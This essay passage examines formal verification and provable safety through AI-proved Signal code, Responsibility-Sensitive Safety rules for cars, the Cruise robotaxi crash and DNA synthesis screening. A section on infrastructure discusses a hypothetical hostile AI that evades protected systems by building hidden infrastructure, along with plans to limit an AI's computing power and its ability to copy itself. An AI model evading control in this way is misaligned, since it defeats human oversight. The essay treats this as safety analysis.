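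### Signal in 2026

The messaging app Signal is the largest test so far of what AI can do for verified security. It encrypts each message so that only the intended recipient's devices can read it. The Signal Shot project aims to verify both the app's protocol (the rules by which two devices agree on keys and exchange messages) and the Rust code that implements it. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, says it runs the project jointly with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation.

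*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) divides the work into stages. The project first proves that the abstract protocols are secure against a model of an attacker, and separately proves that individual functions in the code are correct. It then has to connect these two sets of proofs. People write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and the project's tools show every assumption that remains unproved.

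One function in the slides does arithmetic on a very large number, which it stores in five 64-bit pieces. Its programmers wrote it for speed, and a reader can't easily tell whether it is correct. The specification is much clearer. The output must equal the input modulo a certain prime, and each piece must stay below a fixed limit. Cryptographic code contains many functions like this, where people can judge the specification without trusting the code.

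Proofs about the design of Signal's protocol are at least ten years old. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) analyses a model similar to one its author analysed in 2016. Connecting such proofs to the code people run has taken longer. By 2025 the security company Cryspen had verified the core of one new component, but the company's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away".

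Google DeepMind closed much of that gap in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved key security properties of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol, down to the processor's machine instructions. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and produced ten theorems.

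Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a device's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that protection returns after a temporary break-in. Signal achieves both with a mechanism called a ratchet. The device computes each new key from the previous one in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, then deletes the previous one. The two devices also keep mixing in fresh random values, which a thief who has lost access doesn't know.

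Cryptographers had worked for decades on what "secure" should mean for such a protocol, including what an attacker can intercept, alter or steal. Tegmark and Omohundro praise this work and want to extend it to hardware. DeepMind's researchers could draw on it when they and several AI models wrote the specifications. Human experts reviewed every specification.

That review matters because the 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that Lean cannot check against anything, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A reader commenting on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asks who is going to read six million lines, and estimates that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000. Nobody has to read the proofs, because Lean checks them, but someone does need to read the 26,000 lines, which by the same estimate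 would fill about 900 pages.

To test whether their specifications were strong enough, the researchers also put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. A specification as weak as "the output is in order" would have missed such bugs. Two known bugs are a small sample, but the same kind of test would have exposed many of the faulty specifications in the vericoding benchmark.

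The theorems cover a small program built around Signal's code for one-to-one chats, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). According to VPNLab.io, the omissions include group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, the use of several devices, and leaks through timing or power consumption. The proofs also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound.

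Building blocks can also have faulty specifications. During a public quarrel with Cryspen, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in Cryspen's verified cryptographic library, which Signal's new ratchet uses. One was a wrong rounding constant in the mathematical specification of a key-exchange method.

A correct proof about keys also does not establish whose keys they are. The app gets a contact's key from a server. As The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* points out, if the server supplies a different key, the encryption works as designed but protects a message to somebody else. Signal lets users compare "safety numbers" to detect this, and outside auditors now check the keys as well. Neither measure helps when users choose the wrong contact themselves. The encryption was not at fault in March 2025, when the American national security adviser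 mistakenly added a journalist to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen.

Signal nevertheless supports the advocates' answer better than any earlier example. Many people depend on it, the specifications describe things its users want, and AI did in weeks what had been too expensive to do. The proofs concern only who can read or forge a message, so they do not require a definition of harm.

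### Protecting a system and protecting everyone else from it

A program with no internal faults can still be part of a disaster. In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars with software that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked with a verification tool, PropCheck, to guarantee that flaws in the code would not make it fail. A critic of Tegmark and Omohundro points out that nobody had a proof about the landing. The guarantee did not even cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

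By the critic's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software failure would lower the chance of losing a mission from about 50% to about 40%. Verification alone might achieve less, because some software failures begin in the requirements. The software requirements for the Mars Polar Lander, for example, did not cover the jolt of its legs unfolding. Investigators concluded that the lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered that jolt as touchdown and shut off the engines.

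A lander has one job, and engineers can at least list what might go wrong with it. The task is much larger for a program that can reach other people's systems. Compare a proof that program P is protected with a proof that P is harmless:

protected: for every sequence of inputs, P keeps its own rules
harmless: for every system S that P can affect, and every way P can affect it, S comes to no harm

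The statement about protection is only about P, whose code the prover has, while the one about harmlessness is about every S, so proving it requires a model and a definition of harm for each one.

A commenter in the same debate, who favours attaching proofs to code, describes a database server somewhere on the internet running MySQL 5.1.32, an old version with an undiscovered bug. A certain series of ordinary, permitted requests triggers the bug, and a programmer would have to specify that a new program never sends such a series. Banning malformed requests wouldn't help, because each request is well formed. Banning all effects outside the program would make it safe but useless. The proof checker would need the code of every server the program might contact. This is an easy case, because software follows exact rules and an analyst can reproduce the bug. The commenter expects biology to be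 far harder.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that the harm may come from how someone uses a verified program. Suppose developers release an AI system only as a tool that answers questions. Hatfield-Dodds expects somebody to ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. That person then needs only a few more lines of code to send the commands to the robot, tell the system what happened and ask again in a loop. This turns the tool into an agent, although its code hasn't changed and its proof is still valid.

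The argument applies to tools that give general advice. A verified sorting program still only sorts when it is put in a loop. Tegmark and Omohundro could also reply that the loop is itself code, and they want powerful hardware to run only code that comes with a proof. Somebody would then have to specify what the loop may do with the robot, and for a robot with many uses that is close to specifying harm.

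Asked in the debate whether he hoped to prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, Omohundro says his focus is narrower, on securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attacks, and hardware that does not leak signals. He answers the objection that no method can verify every program by saying that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He adds that once the hardware that runs AI has provable protections, people can firmly limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

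This is a reasonable answer to the database example. If each server's owner proves that the server withstands every possible series of requests, nobody has to prove that a new program will avoid the dangerous ones. Many ordinary proofs, each about one system and written by people who have its code, replace an impossible proof about all other systems. The work on seL4 and Signal suggests that such proofs are feasible, and AI is making them much less work.

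This does require the owners to act. Omohundro expects a difficult transition, with possible loss of life, while older systems remain in use. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure and build its own somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge. In the end state he envisions, every AI must run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that is the most dangerous.

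Omohundro also wants social mechanisms that resist manipulation. The method helps less here because, while engineers can replace a database server that they cannot prove secure, they cannot make its users immune to deceptive messages.

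## Self-driving cars: specifying a safe distance

A carmaker can specify how much room its cars leave other people on the road, though it cannot replace those people the way the owner of a database server can replace its software. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote such a specification as a set of formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

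### Never causing a crash

No car that drives on public roads can meet the natural specification, which is that it never collides with anything. On a motorway, a car often has others in front, behind and on both sides, and if one of them swerves into it, no manoeuvre will prevent the collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require only that the car never cause a crash. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which says that people must take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others, and break it down into five common-sense rules:

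1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the approach of the same name (RSS), describes it as more about breaking safety down into conditions that someone can check than about how to drive safely. RSS defines a safe distance for each pair of road users. When the distance stops being safe, each of them must make a "proper response", such as braking at a certain rate. Anyone who doesn't is responsible for a crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, nobody collides.

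They wanted a proof because testing would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't solve this, because the company would have to show that the simulated drivers react to each new version of the software as real drivers would.

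A car can meet the weaker requirement and still hurt people. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to continue at normal speed, assuming that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. The car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked van will not dash into the road.

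Such assumptions are hard to avoid, because a car that allowed for a sprinting child behind every van would crawl through most streets. But the assumptions make "not responsible" a proxy for "safe", and that proxy is better suited to deciding who is liable for a collision than to predicting whether a child will be hit.

### The following distance

The first of the five rules has the simplest mathematics. When one car follows another in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

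d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

- v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it must brake afterwards;
- B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before its brakes come on, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

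Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is one second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car may speed up to 22 m/s and cover 21 m before it brakes, then cover another 60.5 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m while braking. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction over time. The rear car starts only when the gap is safe, and it may drive without restriction while the gap stays safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, and then it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula gives exactly the distance this response needs in the worst case, so the cars don't collide during the response. If the car stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped until the gap is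 safe. Whenever the gap becomes safe again, the same argument applies.

If the front car instead brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 m, and the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 m, which is 5 m more than it has. In the worst case the rule allows, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). The proof is still valid, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less. The worst case is unlikely. A rear car that held its speed for a second and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop with more than 30 m to spare. The formula includes a large margin, but the proof can't be used to predict its size on a given day.

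The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes and tyres are. Setting B very high would be safer, but if B is infinite, the rule treats every car in front as though it were standing still. The choice of numbers has a large effect on the answer:

| Assumptions | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 81.5 m |
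| Rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 26.3 m |

(Each of the last four rows changes one number from the example.) The two-second rule that many driving instructors teach gives 40 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these numbers, because the numbers determine what each driver is allowed to assume about the others. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), RSS rules already had uses in regulations, in standards and in assigning liability. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of behaviour a safety model should make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but doesn't set the values.

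In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say the world model behind a safety proof should, where feasible, overestimate what could happen. For braking, that would push the gap towards 81.5 m, and on a busy road other cars would keep moving into it. They also warn that a self-driving car's test record may become a poor guide to its safety if people drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. A value of B based on how people brake today could become unreliable in the same way.

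### Ranking rules that conflict

A car also has to obey the speed limit, stay in its lane and reach its destination, and sometimes it can't do all of these and avoid a collision too. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy dealt with this using a rulebook, which is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule gives every possible course of events a score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. A car that has to exceed the limit will then exceed it as little as possible.

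The ranking determines which of two courses of events, x and y, is preferable:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does,
there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less

Suppose an obstacle appears and the car has no time to stop. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double line and miss it. The rule against collisions ranks higher than the rule about double lines, so the car crosses.

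If crossing would mean hitting an oncoming vehicle, either choice leads to a collision. For this case, Censi and colleagues use two rules, one against collisions that are the car's own fault and a lower-ranked one against collisions that other road users cause. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The researchers say this example fully captures the idea behind RSS.

The example also shows a weakness of strict rankings, which is that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even the slightest extra violation of a higher one. A car with only these two rules would accept a deadly collision that was someone else's fault in order to avoid scraping a bumper through its own fault.

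One could put a rule about injuries at the top. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This formally measures one kind of harm, and it is sensible for a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone, because the car scores better by braking. But it is only a proxy, since a car that has stopped with a wheel on someone's leg transfers no kinetic energy, even though it may still be injuring them.

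A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. For example, a car passing an obstacle might have to choose between staying in its lane and leaving more space, and a general rulebook can leave that choice to a local one. Censi and colleagues prove that ranking two previously unranked rules, or adding a new rule at the bottom of the ranking, never reverses a preference the rulebook already contains.

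They would ideally have national regulations, based on public discussion, set the priorities between conflicting rules. The mathematics of a rulebook fits in a few lines, so most of the work is agreeing on the ranking and the scores. That is still easier than defining harm for every situation, because people can list the kinds of conflict that arise on roads and argue about them one at a time.

### The Cruise crash

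On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published a report by its lawyers on the company's dealings with regulators, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

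The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the taxi's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi was traveling at 19 mph and began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, adding to her injuries.

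Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a serious collision and to pull over into the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a less serious one. The choice depended partly on which side of the taxi had been hit, which the software worked out from where it had tracked the object just before the impact. At that moment the taxi's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, recorded a side collision and chose to pull over.

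The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response shouldn't have moved it. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not treat the taxi's position as a place to stop.

A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. After 5.8 seconds, a mismatch in wheel speeds put the taxi into a "degraded state", which made it stop. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

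Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The software did what its designers had specified after a side collision, so a valid proof that it followed their rules would not have changed the outcome. Six years earlier, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had distinguished functional safety, meaning that the hardware and software work as designed, from nominal safety, meaning that the resulting decisions are safe. They pointed out that a car with perfect functional safety can still cause crashes.

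The designers' rule was also questionable. The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the definition doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. Getting out of traffic makes sense for a car that has broken down, but not for one with a person underneath. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

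Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, according to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Cruise described the defect as the car trying to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it is. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in the first place. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her if it had begun to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Even so, Exponent concluded that the collision may not have been avoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, pointing out that the taxi had accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. It had also tracked both her and the Nissan without accounting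 for the possibility that they might collide.

The RSS rule for following another car would have prevented the second movement if the software had applied it to the pedestrian's true position. Under that rule, a stationary car must not start driving when the gap is unsafe, and a gap of zero is unsafe. But the software had recorded the pedestrian as beside the taxi and out of its way, and applying the rule to that position would not have prevented the movement.

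### Specifying the car as a whole

The critic who pointed out that nobody had a proof about the Mars landing considers self-driving cars a good test of formal verification. Lives depend on these cars, and companies have invested heavily in making them safe, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers' proofs cover simplified models of the road, often over short periods. The critic expects such proofs to improve and help save thousands of lives, but not to become guarantees about real traffic.

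In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) agree about much of the difficulty. They doubt that anyone can list all the features of rush-hour traffic that a model would need. A model that allowed for every conceivable behaviour would not help, because the verifier would report many dangers that never arise in practice. They also cannot say how to specify the part of the car that tells people from other objects.

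They propose leaving that part without a specification and writing one for the whole car, such as that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. They think writing this specification "should be straightforward", and it doesn't refer to any machine-learning component. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that takes this approach, evaluating a perception system by whether its mistakes lead the whole car to violate its specification.

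This does avoid some hard definitions. If a car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian but leaves enough room for either, the mistake does no harm. The Cruise crash supports this. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a large object, such as a vehicle, as a possible person, and Exponent concluded that its trouble identifying the pedestrian did not contribute to the decision to pull over. The software needed information about where she was rather than a better definition of a person.

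The approach still needs some definitions. A car that keeps its distance from every object will brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, and the driver behind may not stop in time. To exempt plastic bags, somebody has to specify how to tell them from stones, which is part of the problem that Seshia and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A proof about the whole car also needs a premise about its sensors. For example:

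for every object near the car,
the sensors report its distance with an error of at most ε

If this premise is true, the car can keep a measured gap of d + ε, and the real gap will be at least d. (Speeds need a similar premise.) The premise is easy to write down, but it was false in San Francisco, and no proof about the code can establish it, because its truth depends on dirt, glare, rain and the angle of a person's leg.

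The critic is therefore right about what the proofs cover, and Seshia and colleagues are largely right that people can write the specification. For a car, the model gap looks like a bigger obstacle than the intention gap. People disagree about how cautious a car should be, but they can express that disagreement in a few numbers and rankings, whereas nobody can list everything that might stop a sensor from detecting a person.

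Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers work out which assumptions a proof depends on and have the car check them as it drives. The Cruise taxi's check on wheel speeds shows how this can help. Although the check had nothing to do with pedestrians, it detected that the car was not moving as it should and probably spared the pedestrian from being dragged further. Some assumptions are harder to check in time. A car can measure how hard the one in front is braking, but if it measures 10 m/s² when the rule assumed at most 8, the gap is already too small.

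RSS can also make a car safer even if nobody has verified the software that normally drives it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes a design in which a complex system, such as a neural network, drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a switch gives control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. The switch returns control once the condition holds again with some margin. Engineers need proofs only for the switch and the simple program, so they don't have to turn the network's driving skill into readable code, which Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would require. However, the switch relies on the distances the sensors measure, so it will not react to a person the sensors fail to detect.

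## DNA synthesis machines: specifying a dangerous sequence

A DNA synthesis machine may contribute to harm months after it makes a sequence, in a place its manufacturer doesn't know about, whereas a person hurt by a car is normally within range of the car's sensors. Advocates and critics of provable safety argue about DNA synthesis more than any other example. They often misunderstand each other because they have two different specifications in mind.

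DNA is a long chain of four kinds of units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A synthesis machine takes a text in those four letters and builds the matching molecule. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA online from specialised companies, though they can now also buy a benchtop machine and make their own. Biologists use synthetic DNA to study genes and to develop medicines and vaccines, but someone could also use it to make a toxin or a dangerous virus.

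### A list or an effect

A safe machine could be one that cannot make anything on a list of known dangers, or one that makes only what is safe for people:

list: for every sequence s that the machine makes, and every entry t on the list,
s does not match t

effect: for every sequence s that the machine makes, and every use that anyone makes of s,
nobody comes to harm

Checking the list specification means comparing texts. Once people have agreed on the list and on what counts as a match, a program can compare an order with each entry and refuse it if any matches. A proof that this program never lets a match through would be no harder to understand than the proof about sorting, and it would cover far more cases than anyone could test. There are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 letters, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

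That proof involves no biology. Biologists contribute earlier, when they choose the entries and decide how close a match has to be. Requiring an exact copy would be too narrow because living things vary. But a loose standard would block a lot of harmless work, because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. Although this leaves an intention gap, experts can check what the program accepts and refuses, and adjust the standard.

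The effect specification needs a definition of harm, which is itself hard to write, and a way to predict what a molecule will do. A one-letter change in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, shows why the prediction is difficult. People who inherit the changed gene from both parents have sickle-cell disease, while those who inherit it from one parent are usually healthy and have some protection against malaria. Whether the change does harm depends on the rest of a person's DNA and on whether they live where there is malaria, and a machine cannot determine either from the sequence.

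### What the two papers propose

Tegmark and Omohundro seem to want the effect specification. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a deadly virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones, and they argue that proofs could stop the attack at every stage. An AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Tegmark and Omohundro don't say what the proof for the machine would have to show. Readers have naturally taken "safety" here to mean safety for humans, as it does for the designs, but that reading fits poorly with the paper's advice to begin with properties that are easy to specify.

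They also compare their scheme to drug regulation, in which a company must prove to government experts that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it. This comparison counts against the effect specification. Drug companies "prove" safety with trials on people, because nobody can deduce a drug's effects reliably enough from its chemical structure. The trials yield statistics about the patients who took part, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after the drug is on sale.

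The Guaranteed Safe AI paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, contains both specifications. A passage on tasks that need no complex specification or world model mentions "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", where "certain pathogens" means a list. Example 4.7, on the screening and synthesis of DNA and similar molecules, is much more ambitious. The system must reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that can damage health, and it must accept sequences with potential for uses that are good for health. The example describes the world model only as the "relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

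No program could satisfy Example 4.7 if it is read literally. Drug companies make insulin with microbes that carry the human insulin gene. Insulin keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose can kill. The system would have to reject the gene because someone could use it to make a substance that can damage health, and accept it because it has a use that is good for health. It would also have to both reject and accept many sequences that vaccine developers need.

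The example's last line suggests a way out, which is to check whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a "conservatively specified bound". Somebody then has to choose the bound. Suppose that customers place a million orders a year, that the bound for each order is one in a million, and that every order is exactly at the bound. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful order in a year is

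1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1%, the bound has to be about one in 100 million, and nobody has the data to estimate a risk that small for a sequence no one has made. The risk also depends on the customer. An insulin manufacturer and a poisoner may order the same sequence, so a specification that refers only to sequences has to treat them alike.

### Predicting what a sequence does

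Critics of provable safety have mostly attacked the effect specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds interprets Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing that synthesis machines formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't yet know what some human DNA does. According to Hatfield-Dodds, about 40% of the RNA (the molecules that cells copy from DNA) is unknown, and researchers recently discovered that some RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles, for reasons no one understands. Verifying that DNA is safe would also require quantum chemistry calculations on a scale far beyond the state of the art.

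The thousand years is a figure of speech, and AI has already sped up parts of biology. The objection about unknown RNA is stronger, because nobody can write a world model that includes the effects of molecules whose function is unknown.

The critic who compared provable safety with the Mars landing argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do to someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years, and estimates how far current simulations are from that. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell" of two billion atoms, which is much simpler than a human cell. It was one of the most advanced simulations of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell, and none of them affected any other, simulating one body for one year would take almost a billion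 billion times as much computation.

A simulation also has to start from an accurate description of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues admit in a footnote that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics. They would infer these facts from data and allow cautiously for the remaining uncertainty. The critic thinks this problem deserves more than a footnote. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and people still had to correct errors in it by hand.

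The critic overstates what these figures rule out. Doctors learned that the known pathogens are dangerous by seeing patients, without needing a simulation. A world model can also be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. The most cautious model would treat every sequence as dangerous until there was good evidence that it was safe. The machine would then make only sequences on an approved list, and a program can check each request against that list. This could work for a factory that makes the same few products every day, but not for a research laboratory, which often needs sequences that nobody has studied yet. As with the cars that keep an 81.5-metre gap, the stronger guarantee makes the machine less useful.

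One commenter called the simulation argument a straw man. The commenter agreed that simulating whole bodies would be essentially impossible, but said the real proposal was to check narrower questions about whether someone was using a machine to make something harmful, and quoted the passage about "certain pathogens". The commenter is right about that passage, but the critic was discussing Example 4.7, which does require a bound on the risk of harm from any given sequence. The commenter also conceded that some of the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims was reasonable.

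In Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, an AI designs the virus, and a list of known pathogens may not include a new design. The commenter doesn't mention this limitation. The list is still valuable because it protects against people who want to make a known pathogen. But the narrower proposal is feasible because it leaves out predicting a sequence's effects, which is necessary for stopping the virus in the scenario.

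A US National Research Council committee considered this choice long before either paper, in its 2010 report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that American law controls most strictly, and the law identifies them by name. The committee examined whether DNA sequences could replace the names. It concluded that nobody could predict from a new organism's sequence alone whether it would have the properties that make an agent dangerous, such as the ability to cause disease or to spread, and that this would not change in the near future. It considered a more modest system feasible, which would use sequences to decide whether something belongs with a known select agent or with its harmless relatives.

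American law also requires officials to consider whether treatments and vaccines exist when they decide which agents to list. A new vaccine can make an agent less dangerous without changing its DNA. Officials can revise the list when this happens, but a specification that mentions only the sequence cannot express the change.

More recent assessments are somewhat more hopeful about single molecules. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies found that AI tools could already help to design individual molecules, but that the data needed to predict the traits of a whole virus were lacking. AI has improved a great deal since then. Better models can learn more from the available data, but they cannot entirely replace missing experiments. For the most dangerous traits, there are good reasons not to do those experiments.

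A learned predictor could still be part of a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use neural networks for concepts that are hard to define by hand, so a machine might have to meet this condition:

for every sequence s that the machine makes,
the predictor's danger score for s is below a fixed limit

Engineers could easily prove this about a machine. The proof would show that the machine follows the predictor, whose score is a proxy for danger. The score could be wrong on sequences unlike any in the predictor's training data, which is where people most need it to be right.

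### What counts as a sequence of concern in 2026

People who write screening rules have moved back and forth between lists and effects. According to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, the department told companies in its 2010 guidance to look for sequences unique to regulated agents, which is a specification by list. The revised 2023 guidance defines "sequences of concern" as all sequences that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not they come from a regulated agent. This definition specifies an effect, and companies have to find out which sequences have it.

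In 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says that recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements. Officials planned to expand the definition of a sequence of concern by October 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they meant to draw on advances including better evidence about which sequences contribute to disease, better ways to recognise different sequences with the same function, and models that assess unknown sequences. Some of these advances would have moved screening considerably closer to predicting a sequence's effects.

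Before that date, a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. Its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security think tank NTI, describes sequences of concern as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain both a list and an algorithm for determining them, so in practice a sequence of concern will be whatever the list and algorithm identify as one. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified.

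This definition is convenient for a proof because it gives a program something exact to check. NIST can also update it as biologists learn more. But each update changes the specification, so last year's proof shows only that the machine refused the sequences on last year's list.

"Verified" means something different here than in mathematics. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers, describes a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to NIST checking screeners against its standards. NIST will also have testers try to fool screeners and suppliers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王's (2026) news report for *China Science Daily*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change real progress but doubts whether NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

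The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio also relies on tests. One of its goals for 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), is that 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic trials. Meeting that goal would be far from a guarantee, but the trials check whether a company's staff and procedures work, which a proof about the screening program would not. The people who set the trials have to know which sequences are dangerous, so a good result is little evidence that providers would catch dangers nobody has recognised.

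Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which providers might let an order through. This goal is harder to combine with formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, praise specifications that all parties can audit. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a technique that might help, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A manufacturer could use one to show that its machine follows an approved list without publishing the list, though outsiders would still have to trust whoever approved it.

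The new American policy also requires suppliers to verify who is ordering, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A legitimate laboratory can therefore obtain a sequence that a stranger could not, which deals with the problem of insulin better than Example 4.7 does. A formal specification can require a supplier to complete these checks, but someone must still judge whether a customer is honest.

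One of the policy's rules comes close to what Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Leaving out that exception, the rule is

for every job that the machine carries out,
a verified screener authorised that job beforehand

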